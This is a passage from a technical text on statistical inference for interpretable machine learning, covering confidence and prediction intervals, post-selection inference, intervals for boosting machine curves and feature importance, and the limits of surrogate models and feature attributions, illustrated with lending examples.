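If the lender drew many samples of 100 loans and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true slope. This does not mean that the true slope has a 95% chance of lying between 1.0 and 3.0, because the true slope is fixed and this particular interval either contains it or does not. If the lender retrained the model on a fresh sample of the same size, the new slope would land between 1.0 and 3.0 only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the interval's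 width by √2 to get a reproduction interval, which concerns the learning procedure and here runs from about 0.6 to 3.4.

Salih and Wang doubt that confidence intervals make linear models easier to interpret. They ask what width would count as good certainty, and cite examples in which an interval's width is a poor guide to precision. For a least-squares slope, though, the width is proportional to the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies between samples. How narrow the interval has to be depends on the decision it informs. Even a narrow interval for a coefficient can leave individual predictions uncertain. With 10,000 loans instead of 100, the interval for the slope would shrink to about 1.9 to 2.1, but 95% of individual losses would still be spread up to about 20 above or below the line.

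### When the relationship is not a straight line

If the true relationship is curved, the fitted slope estimates the slope of the best linear approximation, the line with the smallest expected squared error. The ordinary standard error can then be wrong. Buja and colleagues show that curvature makes the slope vary between samples even when the outcomes contain no noise.

Let y = x², with x uniform on [0, 1], so that the best-fitting line has slope 1. A sample with more high values of x gives a steeper line. The ordinary standard error formula assumes the residuals are noise of the same size everywhere, but here they are largest at the two ends, where cases have the most influence on the slope. In large samples, the ordinary standard error is about 20% too small, and a nominal 95% interval covers the best slope only about 88% of the time.

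The sandwich standard error corrects this by using each case's own squared residual, rᵢ²:

SE(b) = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² rᵢ²) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Replacing every rᵢ² with σ² gives back the ordinary formula. With several features, the matrix is

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (XᵀDX) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where D has the squared residuals on its diagonal. The name comes from the two identical outer matrices. One squared residual is a poor estimate of the variance for its case, but the errors average out over a large sample. The resulting interval is valid for the best linear approximation whether or not the truth is linear, and whether or not the noise is the same size everywhere.

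Buja and colleagues compared the two standard errors in their model of homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The table gives the 95% intervals calculated from their figures.

| Feature | Coefficient | Ordinary interval | Sandwich interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant property (%) | 4.63 | 2.9 to 6.4 | 2.0 to 7.3 |
| Industrial property (%) | 0.91 | 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Median income ($1,000s) | −0.18 | −0.55 to 0.18 | −0.39 to 0.03 |

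An analyst who used the ordinary interval would conclude that homelessness rises with industrial property, but the sandwich interval includes zero. For income, the sandwich interval is narrower. In theory, the ratio of the two standard errors can be any positive number.

The bootstrap gave almost the same results as the sandwich estimator. To use it, the analyst draws new samples from the existing cases with replacement, refits the model to each sample and measures how much the coefficients vary. Resampling whole cases is important because another version, which keeps the features fixed and reshuffles the residuals, relies on the linear model being correct.

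An example in *Assumption Lean Regression* shows how the choice of standard error can affect a check of signs. The model predicts how many charges the police filed against each of 10,000 people arrested in one city. One would expect people first charged when young to face more charges later, but the coefficient for age at first charge was positive, with a p-value of 0.001 under the ordinary formula. (A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero.) With the sandwich standard error, the p-value rose to 0.19. A specialist who trusted the ordinary interval might have tried to explain a sign that could easily be due to chance.

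The sandwich formula is justified only in large samples, is less precise than the ordinary formula when the linear model is correct, and can be distorted by a few extreme cases. Both formulas also assume independent cases, which is questionable for neighbouring census tracts.

### Intervals for predictions

A valid confidence interval for the best line's height at a point is not a valid interval for the true value there. For y = x² on [0, 1], the best line predicts −1/6 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks toward −1/6 and eventually excludes 0.

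An analyst can still get a valid interval for new outcomes by measuring how large the model's errors are. Conformal prediction does this for any model. In its simplest version, the analyst:

1. trains the model on part of the data;
2. calculates the absolute size of its error on each of, say, 999 other cases;
3. finds the 950th smallest of these errors, q;
4. predicts that each new outcome will lie within q of the model's prediction.

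If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This holds for any model, whether it is a linear model, an ensemble of 10,000 trees or a foundation model. Prediction intervals are therefore no reason to prefer an interpretable model. If a black box makes smaller errors, its intervals will usually be narrower.

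The 95% is an average over all new cases. If a tenth of applicants had short credit histories, and the intervals covered only 70% of them but 97.8% of everyone else, the overall rate would still be 95%. Conformal intervals describe how far a fitted model's predictions are from new outcomes, but as Fang and colleagues note, they do not directly provide an interval for each feature's effect.

### Correlated features

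An interval for a feature's effect becomes wider when other features in the model carry similar information. For two features with correlation r, correlation multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by

1 / √(1 − r²).

At r = 0.9, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√0.19, or about 2.3. The standard error of 0.5 in the earlier example would become about 1.15, and the interval of 1.0 to 3.0 would widen to about −0.2 to 4.2. The lender would need about 5.3 times as many loans to restore the original width. This number, 1/(1 − r²), is the variance inflation factor. With more than two features, r² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict linearly. For the lender who includes both monthly and annual income, r² is 1 and the variance inflation factor is infinite.

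The intervals are wide because when two features nearly always move together, few cases differ on only one of them, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. Some combinations of the coefficients can still be estimated precisely. If both features have the same standard deviation, the standard error of the sum of their coefficients is about 0.51, almost as small as that of a single uncorrelated feature's coefficient, while the standard error of the difference is about 2.2. The lender can accurately estimate how the predicted loss changes when both features rise by one unit, but not how to divide that effect between them.

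Salih and Wang argue that when features change together, it is unrealistic to compare cases that differ in only one of them. They note that medical researchers often cannot drop a correlated feature, because each one has its own clinical meaning. If nobody needs the separate effects, an interval for their sum avoids the problem. Dropping a feature would narrow the interval for the one that remains, but its coefficient would then measure something else. If the analyst decides what to drop by looking at the results, the remaining intervals are no longer valid.

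### Choosing features and testing them on the same data

Suppose a lender tests 20 independent features, none of which has anything to do with default. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the lender reports only the significant features, every reported interval will be wrong, because all the true coefficients are zero and these intervals exclude zero.

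Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured the problem in simulations with nominal 90% intervals. When they selected the largest of several estimates and there was no real signal, the interval covered the true value less than 1% of the time. For the average outcome in one region of a regression tree, coverage was 35.8%. The tree algorithm chooses splits that make the regions look different, so it tends to pick regions whose averages are extreme by chance. With a strong signal, coverage was close to 90% in both cases, because nearly every sample led to the same choice.

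The same problem therefore affects small trees and scorecards. The algorithm behind the seven-line FICO scorecard chose the features and cut-offs from the training data, so ordinary confidence intervals for its points could be badly wrong. People also make choices that no software records, such as when they inspect residual plots or decide afterwards that a feature is not worth the cost of collecting (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013, *Valid post-selection inference*).

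### Four remedies and what they estimate

Before correcting for selection, the lender must decide which coefficient to estimate. Berk and colleagues contrast two views. On the full-model view, the model with all candidate features defines the coefficients, and dropping a feature means estimating its coefficient as zero. On the submodel view, each coefficient compares cases that match only on the features the analyst kept. If an analyst of the invented flu data drops old age, the target for vaccination is −4 percentage points on the full-model view and +0.8 on the submodel view. With 20 candidate features, each feature appears in 2¹⁹ possible models, so there are about 10.5 million submodel coefficients.

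**Sample splitting.** The analyst chooses the features on one part of the data and calculates ordinary intervals for the submodel coefficients on the rest. The choice can be informal because the second part plays no role in it. With an even split, which *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) describes as a good compromise, the intervals are about 41% wider than those from the full sample. A region chosen by a tree might contain no held-out cases, which leaves no information about it. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) warns that an analyst could try several random splits and report the most favourable. A lender can guard against this by recording the split before anyone looks at the data.

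**Conditional selective inference.** The analyst uses all the data for both selection and inference, but compares the estimate only with samples that would have led to the same choice. Suppose a lender estimates several effects independently, each with a standard error of 1, and reports the largest, which is 2.5. The ordinary interval is 0.5 to 4.5. If the runner-up was 0.5, the corrected interval is about 0.1 to 4.5, because the winner would have won in most samples anyway. If the runner-up was 2.4, the corrected interval is about −34 to 3.5, because any winning estimate had to exceed 2.4, so an estimate of 2.5 provides very little information about the true effect.

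Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals can be infinitely wide on average. The method also requires a selection rule with an explicit mathematical description. Researchers have worked this out for several algorithms, including the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Adding a little random noise to the selection step can make the intervals much narrower. In simulations with two-level regression trees, Neufeld and colleagues found that this randomised version gave narrower intervals than sample splitting when both identified the true regions equally well. However, its guarantee required knowing the variance of the noise in the data.

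**Simultaneous intervals.** Berk and colleagues widen the intervals enough that together they cover all the coefficients in all the submodels in 95% of samples. Whichever submodel the analyst then selects, and for whatever reason, its intervals all cover their coefficients in at least 95% of samples. With 20 uncorrelated features, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to about 3.0, and the interval of 1.0 to 3.0 becomes 0.5 to 3.5. Correlation can raise the multiplier further, but with 20 features and a known noise variance it stays below 5.6. The method assumes normally distributed noise of constant size and a valid estimate of its variance, but it doesn't require any of the models to be correct.

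Neufeld and colleagues object that this guarantee averages over good and bad selections. They simulated several candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and used simultaneous 90% intervals. The interval for the selected candidate covered its true effect 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when a candidate with no real effect was selected. They accept that others may reasonably prefer the average guarantee, particularly when a guarantee conditional on the selection would make the intervals too wide to use.

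**The debiased lasso.** The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so an interval centred on one of them would be in the wrong place. Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, reviews a correction by Javanmard and Montanari:

corrected coefficients = b + (1/n) M Xᵀ(y − Xb),

where b now stands for the lasso coefficients and M is an approximate inverse of XᵀX/n. With one standardised feature, suppose that the least-squares slope is 2.0 and the lasso shrinks it to 1.7. The residuals still contain a slope of 0.3, and the correction adds it back. When there are more features than cases, no exact inverse exists, so some bias remains. The remaining bias is negligible only if

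s × ln(p) / √n

is small, where s is the number of features with nonzero true coefficients and p is the number of candidates. For the American income survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features, leaving out constants, s would have to be well below seven.

Smith repeated part of the original simulations and found that the corrected intervals had reliable coverage. The intervals apply to full-model coefficients and assume that the full linear model is correct. Coverage is guaranteed only for one feature at a time, so an analyst who reports only the significant features still needs a simultaneous correction.

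| Remedy | Coefficient estimated | When the guarantee holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Submodel | After any choice made on the first part | Less data for each step |
| Conditional selective inference | Submodel | After a choice by a known rule | Sometimes extremely wide |
| Simultaneous intervals | Submodel | On average, after any choice | Always wider |
| Debiased lasso | Full model | For each feature, in large samples | Few features may matter |

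All four remedies concern the population. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (Schemet and Friedrich-Welz, 2026) compares sample splitting, conditional selective inference and the debiased lasso for survival data. It treats them as practical answers to one question, which is reasonable for a comparison of methods. But because their targets differ, a lender that switched from sample splitting to the debiased lasso might see a coefficient change sign without either method having failed.

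### Intervals for the curves of a boosting machine

Statisticians have had confidence intervals for some generalised additive models with smooth spline curves since the 1980s. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small trees, and its users have had to rely on the bootstrap, which is slow and has little theoretical support. In January 2026, Fang and colleagues published a theory for modified EBMs.

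A standard EBM adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones. Fang and colleagues average the trees instead. After b rounds, the curve for feature k is

fₖ (after round b) = ((b − 1)/b) × fₖ (after round b − 1) + (λ/b) × (new tree),

where λ is the learning rate. They prove that with enough rounds, the height of each curve at any point settles down to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The least-squares slope is also a weighted sum of outcomes, so the standard error has the same form. It is the noise's standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The 95% interval for the true curve at x is

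f̂ₖ(x)/c ± 1.96 × σ̂ × ‖rₖ(x)‖/c,

where rₖ(x) is the list of weights and ‖rₖ(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The constant c corrects for shrinkage. In the simplest version it is λ/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the averaged curve has half the true height and the analyst doubles it. In another version, which fits each feature's trees to what the other features leave unexplained, c is 1.

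The theory needs more assumptions than the sandwich interval:

- The true relationship is a sum of one curve per feature, and none of the curves is too steep.
- The noise is independent and has the same variance everywhere.
- The choice of splits is independent of the outcomes used to set the values in the leaves, and the way the algorithm chooses splits stops changing after some number of rounds.
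- The features' curves do not overlap too much. The simplest version needs them to be almost unrelated unless λ is very small. The other version allows some overlap, but less as the number of features grows.

If the true relationship contains an interaction, the sandwich interval still covers the best linear approximation, but this theory does not guarantee that the EBM interval covers the best additive one. The theory also does not yet apply to yes-or-no outcomes such as default. Halving the width of the interval for an EBM curve takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a linear coefficient, because the curve is more flexible.

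Fang and colleagues simulated additive data with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features. Their 95% intervals had coverage of 94.5% to 95.1%, compared with 29.0% to 51.1% for bootstrapped standard EBMs. They took about 3 to 12 seconds to compute, while the bootstrap took 21 to 43. These results come from only ten repetitions and concern whole predictions, not individual curves. If coverage was measured on new outcomes, the comparison put the bootstrap at a disadvantage, because its intervals reflect variation between models but not the noise in each outcome. The standard EBMs predicted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 to 1.00 for the modified version.

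On real datasets with roughly 100 features, the modified version's intervals again had coverage of about 95%. This could be checked only for outcomes, because the true curves are unknown in real data. A lender that wants to use the theory has to train the modified model, because the guarantee does not apply to the standard EBMs that did well in accuracy benchmarks.

### Intervals for importance in a black box

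A tree ensemble has no coefficients, but an analyst can still compute a confidence interval for how much its accuracy depends on a feature. The interval's meaning depends on how the analyst removes the feature.

To compute permutation importance, the analyst keeps the fitted model fixed, shuffles one feature across the test cases, and averages the change in each case's loss. Suppose the average change over the 2,615 FICO test customers is 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√2,615, or about 0.008, so the 95% interval is about 0.005 to 0.035. This interval applies only to the fitted model, and retraining the same algorithm on other customers could produce a model in which the feature has a very different importance.

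To study the learning procedure, the analyst has to run it repeatedly on different training sets. Burk and colleagues mention a recommendation to use 25 random splits of the data, each with 90% of the cases for training. The 25 training sets overlap heavily, so treating the results as independent would make the interval too narrow. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio replaces 1/25 in the variance of the average with 1/25 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test cases to training cases, and this makes the interval about 1.9 times as wide.

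The leave-one-covariate-out method (LOCO) fits a model with and without a feature on one part of the data and compares the two models' losses on the rest. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) lists the resulting confidence interval for the difference as needing no assumptions, and intervals for linear coefficients as needing weak ones, although LOCO's test cases do have to be independent. With a single split, the interval applies only to those two fitted models. Repeating the split and refitting extends it to the procedure that fits the models, but Burk and colleagues note that nobody has tested the Nadeau and Bengio correction with LOCO.

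Williamson and colleagues define a feature's importance in the population by comparing the lowest risk that any model could reach using all the features with the lowest it could reach without that feature. These ideal models are unknown, so the analyst approximates them with the strongest learners available, often a combination of several. The result does not describe how any particular model works. With a suitable loss, an importance of zero means that the feature adds no information about the target once the others are known.

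The classifier with the suppressor variable x₂ shows how much the definitions can differ. Its accuracy is 95% with both features.

| Way of removing x₂ | Accuracy without it | Importance | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x₂ and keep the classifier | 78% | 17 points | Fitted model |
| Retrain without x₂ | About 84%, varying with the sample | About 11 points | Learning procedure |
| Use the best possible classifier without x₂ | 84% | 11 points | Population |

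An interval around 17 and an interval around 11 can both be correct.

Correlation between features also affects importance differently from how it affects coefficients. If the outcome is 2x₁ plus noise and x₁ has a variance of 1, removing x₁ raises the lowest possible squared error by 4 when the other features are independent of x₁. If another feature has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ and both are normally distributed, the error rises by only 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. If the data include both monthly and annual income, each has an importance of zero, however much default depends on income. Removing both together measures their joint importance, and xplainfi supports this for groups of features.

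The package does not provide intervals for every measure. It includes SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall performance among its features. The inventors of SAGE proposed intervals, but Burk and colleagues left them out because the intervals' coverage is unclear.

Testing many feature importances, like testing many coefficients, makes false positives more likely. If none of the 23 FICO features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one looked important at the 5% level. Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the chance of any false positive when the analyst wants to confirm a result. For exploration, they consider it enough to limit the expected share of false positives among the features declared important.

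## Testing whether a simple model can stand in for a complex one

An importance score can have a narrow confidence interval and still leave someone's question unanswered. Bordt and colleagues consider this a general problem, because researchers often publish explanation methods without stating what question each one is meant to answer. Bordt and colleagues regard a post-hoc explanation as a statistic of a function, which summarizes a model much as an average income summarizes a large dataset. Such a statistic takes the model, a source of data and sometimes a particular case, and returns a number or a short list of numbers.

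By this definition, SHAP values and gradients are statistics of a function, and so are a model's error rate and the difference between its approval rates for men and women. Calling a statistic an explanation does not make it more useful. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and is clearly connected to that idea. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the features that would reverse a decision, meet this standard because they answer the ordinary question "what would have to change?" In their view, feature attributions do not, because different methods give such different results. They contrast this with computability, for which mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent.

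Analysts should choose the question before choosing a method. The curves of a generalised additive model show how a prediction changes with a feature, but not whether the model would discriminate against a group once it is in use. A lender who wants to know that should calculate a fairness measure directly rather than infer it from attributions.

The main alternative view that Bordt and colleagues discuss is that a model's explanations should resemble those people give for their own behaviour. A lending system would then explain a refusal as a loan officer might, by stating the factors behind it, and people could come to understand and trust the system as they would a colleague. Bordt and colleagues think the similarity is superficial, and doubt that any single statistic could capture an idea as broad as trust. They also expect most explanation methods to be useful mainly to experts, as p-values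 are. Each view covers part of what matters to an applicant refused a loan, who needs reasons that are both understandable and true of the model.

We can test a surrogate by measuring how often the simple model gives the same output as the complex one, and for which cases.

### Whether a small tree exists

Before fitting a surrogate, a lender might want to know whether a good one is possible. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for decision trees. They start with a black box that sorts cases into two categories and a set of simple tests that the tree may use, such as whether a feature exceeds a threshold. A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the black box on a random case, and its depth is the largest number of tests that any case goes through. They then define three properties of the black box:

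- It is approximable if, for every source of data and every error level above zero, some finite tree has an error no higher than that level.
- It is interpretable if a single formula gives a maximum depth for each error level, and the formula holds for every source of data once the error level is low enough.
- It is uniformly interpretable if the formula holds for every source of data and every error level.

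Bressan and colleagues prove that when the set of tests has a finite VC dimension, every black box falls into one of three cases. It is not approximable, it is approximable but not interpretable, or it is uniformly interpretable, with a maximum depth that is the same for all sources of data and all error levels. There are therefore no grades of interpretability in which the required depth grows slowly for some black boxes and quickly for others.

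They illustrate the three cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. Suppose the black box outputs "yes" for points within distance 1 of the centre and "no" otherwise. If the tests can use only the horizontal coordinate, the disc is not approximable. For example, half the data might lie at the centre and half at a point two units directly above it. Every tree gives both points the same output, so it is wrong on half the data.

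If the tests can use any straight line, the disc becomes approximable, because enough short straight pieces can follow its edge as closely as anyone likes. But it is still not interpretable, because the number of pieces the tree needs to separate cases on opposite sides of the edge grows without limit as the cases move closer to it.

The third possibility is a gap around the disc in which no cases fall. If the gap runs from a distance of 1 to 1.1 from the centre, the outline of a regular octagon drawn around the disc fits inside the gap. A tree that tests the eight sides one after another then makes no errors, wherever the cases lie outside the gap. If the gap runs only from 1 to 1.01, a regular polygon needs 23 sides. The depth of such a tree depends on the width of the gap, not on the source of the data.

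The proof shows why there are no intermediate grades. Suppose that, for every source of data, some tree of a fixed depth does slightly better than a coin toss. Then a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can correct the errors of individual trees, and a single larger tree can calculate the vote. To build it, one attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on.

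Combining five three-level trees into one gives a tree with 15 levels and up to 32,768 leaves, so a tree of constant depth can still be far too large to read. The same construction turns an ensemble of 200 three-level trees into a single tree with at most 600 levels that gives the same classification as the ensemble for every input. Every such ensemble is therefore uniformly interpretable in this technical sense, even though the single tree is too large for anyone to read.

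The theorem concerns only whether suitable trees exist. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computing time finding one would take. Their definitions also cover every possible source of data, while a lender cares only about its own applicants. A small tree might match the black box well on those applicants even if it would fail on others, so the lender has to fit a tree and measure how well it matches.

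### Measuring agreement on fresh cases

Suppose a lender has fitted a small tree to a black box's decisions. The lender runs both on 1,000 fresh applicants, and they agree on 940, so the measured agreement is 0.94. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin at 95% confidence of

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043.

The agreement on new applicants from the same source is therefore probably between 0.90 and 0.98. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 applicants. Collecting that many is made easier by the fact that the test compares the tree's predictions with the black box's, so the lender doesn't need to know who repaid and can include applicants it refused. However, the lender must not have used these applicants to fit the tree or to choose among several trees.

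An agreement of 0.94 may be only slightly better than a trivial rule would achieve. If the black box approves 90% of applicants, a rule that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. Agreement is also different from accuracy. If the black box is wrong about 25% of applicants, a tree that disagrees with it on 6% could be wrong about 19% to 31%.

As with prediction intervals, a good average can hide failure in a subgroup. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants have short credit histories. If the tree disagreed with the black box on all 50 and on only ten of the other 950, the overall agreement would still be 0.94. Anyone with a short history who asked why the lender had refused them would get an explanation of a decision the black box did not make. A small tree is prone to this failure because it has few leaves, and using a leaf for a small group raises average agreement only slightly.

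The lender can check for this by measuring agreement separately in each group. With 50 applicants in a group, the margin is 0.19, so the lender needs extra cases from small groups. With 1,000 from each group, the margin is 0.043 for a single group, or 0.058 if the intervals for 20 groups must all hold at once. The lender also has to think of the right groups in advance. Even perfect agreement in every group would not show that the tree uses the same features as the black box, as Rudin illustrates with a surrogate that relies on race.

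### Local surrogates and the width of their neighbourhoods

A local surrogate has to match the black box only near one case, so it can succeed where a small global surrogate fails. But each case needs its own surrogate, which may be based on very little data. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies how well such surrogates predict the black box's outputs on cases not used to fit them.

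The question matters most for methods that fit all the surrogates to the same set of real cases, giving more weight to those near the case being explained. LIME avoids the problem by generating as many artificial neighbours as it needs and running the black box on them. But artificial neighbours may not resemble any real case. In an example based on one by Li and colleagues, the second feature is zero in all real cases, and the black box calculates

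f(x) = x₁ − 10x₁x₂².

For real cases, the output is x₁, so the slope is 1. If an analyst generates neighbours around (0, 0) by adding standard normal noise to both features, the best-fitting linear surrogate has a slope of −9 for x₁. This surrogate mostly describes the black box's output for cases that never occur.

The usual measure of a local surrogate's fidelity takes a real case, generates neighbours, and compares the surrogate with the black box at those neighbours. Li and colleagues swap the roles. Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) takes a real case x, picks a nearby point z, and checks how well the surrogate for z predicts the black box's output at x:

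MNF = E[(f(x) − g(z, x))²],

where g(z, x) is the output at x of the surrogate fitted for z. Despite the name, lower values are better. The comparison always takes place at a real case, which avoids the problem in the example. Li and colleagues acknowledge some disadvantages. If z is in a region with few real cases, its surrogate may mostly describe more common cases nearby. And if two features are always equal in the data, the measure cannot show which one the black box uses.

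They also define a disjointedness factor, which measures how little the neighbourhoods of the m training cases overlap:

ρ = ∫ √((p₁(z)² + p₂(z)² + … + pₘ(z)²) / m) dz,

where pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around case i. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, the square root equals their shared density, which integrates to 1. If no two neighbourhoods overlap, only one of the densities is above zero at any point. Each neighbourhood then contributes 1/√m, and the m contributions add up to √m. Li and colleagues also work out a simplified case in between, in which each neighbourhood evenly covers the same share of the data. If that share is 1%, ρ is 10.

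Their first theorem is about the black box's own accuracy. With high probability, and measuring all errors as averages of squared differences,

error on new cases ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new cases + 4 × MNF on training cases + complexity term.

Their second theorem is about the surrogates:

MNF on new cases ≤ MNF on training cases + complexity term.

In both, the complexity term is proportional to ρ × R × ln m, where R measures how easily the simple surrogate functions can fit random labels. For linear functions, R is typically proportional to 1/√m. With m = 10,000 cases, and leaving out constants and the logarithm, the complexity term is 0.01 if the neighbourhoods are identical. If none of them overlap, ρ is √m, or 100, and the term is 1. Adding cases doesn't reduce it, because the √m in ρ cancels the 1/√m in R, so the bound is useless.

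This happens because each surrogate then has only one case to fit, and a line can pass through any single point, whatever the black box does elsewhere. Wider neighbourhoods contain more cases, but a line is less likely to match the black box across all of them. The bounds are therefore useful only if the black box is nearly linear over neighbourhoods wide enough to overlap. The first theorem implies that such a black box should predict well on new cases if it did well in training, although the factor of 4 makes the guarantee loose.

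Li and colleagues tested both ideas on several regression datasets from the public UCI archive, with neural networks as the black boxes and linear models as the surrogates. At some widths, the surrogates' errors did not rise sharply, and ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2, compared with m^0.5 for neighbourhoods that do not overlap. With growth of m^0.2, the complexity term for 10,000 cases would be about 0.06.

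They then fitted surrogates to half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half. The surrogates overfitted, but on most of the datasets they overfitted less when the neighbourhoods were wider. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the first half rose steadily, while the error on the second half fell over part of the range. An analyst who chose the width using only the error on the first half would therefore make the neighbourhoods too narrow.

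The second theorem requires that the black box be trained and the neighbourhoods chosen using separate data. It also guarantees the surrogates' quality only on average, so a lender could meet the guarantee and still give a particular applicant a badly wrong surrogate.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, measure the quality of a set of explanations by the share of cases whose surrogate is wrong on more than a chosen fraction of its region. They don't use an average because it could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. They consider an outside auditor who doesn't trust the lender and sees only a sample of applicants, the model's decisions, and the local surrogates, each with the region where it is supposed to hold.

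To check a surrogate, an auditor needs to see other applicants in the region the surrogate covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants needed can be roughly inversely proportional to the share of applicants in the smallest region. If a region contains one in 100,000 applicants, a sample of 10,000 records would include, on average, only 0.1 applicants from that region.

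Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. In an artificial example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model classifies those on the middle sphere differently from the rest. Any linear surrogate for a case on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 23 features, as in the FICO data, that limit is one case in 31 billion. Real credit records may be much easier to approximate. Still, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations cannot generally verify the explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

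### What feature attributions cannot settle

SHAP values do not come with a region where they are supposed to hold, so this kind of audit does not apply to them. But people still use attributions to predict how a model will behave. For example, an applicant might assume that a positive value for balance means a lower balance would reduce the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

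Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over a set of reference cases. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and integrated gradients has them under mild conditions on the model.

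The table gives three invented models that predict the probability of default from balance alone. Each model's predicted probability changes linearly between the balances shown. The applicant's balance is 50% of the limit, and the only reference case is a customer at 30%. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 50% minus the output at 30%.

| Balance | Model A | Model B | Model C |
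|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference) | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% (applicant) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| **Attribution for balance** | **0** | **0** | **+15 points** |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but reducing the balance to 45% would lower the predicted probability to 15% in model A and raise it to 25% in model B. Models A and C behave identically for balances between 40% and 60%, yet their attributions differ. So an attribution of zero does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall result.

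The theorem generalises the example to any two ways that a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with balance, and any rule for guessing between them from the attributions. If the rule identifies every rising model with probability at least a, and every falling model with probability at least b, then a + b cannot exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. This is because there is always a pair of models, like A and B, with the same attributions, so the rule cannot distinguish them.

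The proof needs two assumptions. First, some reference cases must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, as the customer with a 30% balance does. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine either behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and an analyst can work out a linear model's behaviour exactly from its attributions.

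This result covers only the worst case, so attributions could still be reliable for most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they are. The first involves a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain sets of reference cases, the attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope in more than a quarter of the models.

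They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then tested how well each feature's attribution predicted whether raising the feature's value would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

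The first of these is a harsh test of SHAP because it treats a high attribution as a prediction that raising the feature will increase the output. SHAP could fail it even on a linear model. In the lender's model of losses, for example, the applicant with a balance of 49% had a negative SHAP value, although a higher balance would increase the predicted loss. The experiment shows that a common way of reading attributions is unreliable, and the theorem shows that no better way of reading them can work for every network.

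*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions also fail for much simpler functions than those in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. It proves an impossibility result for functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that attribute the output to groups of features.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the argument to other kinds of explanation. They suppose that a person knows the class of models the lender uses and the model's prediction for one case. An explanation is informative if it rules out a pattern of predictions on other cases that the person could not already rule out. The table summarises their main results for tabular data. An anchor is a rule, such as "balance above 60% and a recent inquiry", together with the share of cases meeting it that get the same decision.

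| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| A change that reverses the decision | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
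| The smallest change that reverses the decision | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |

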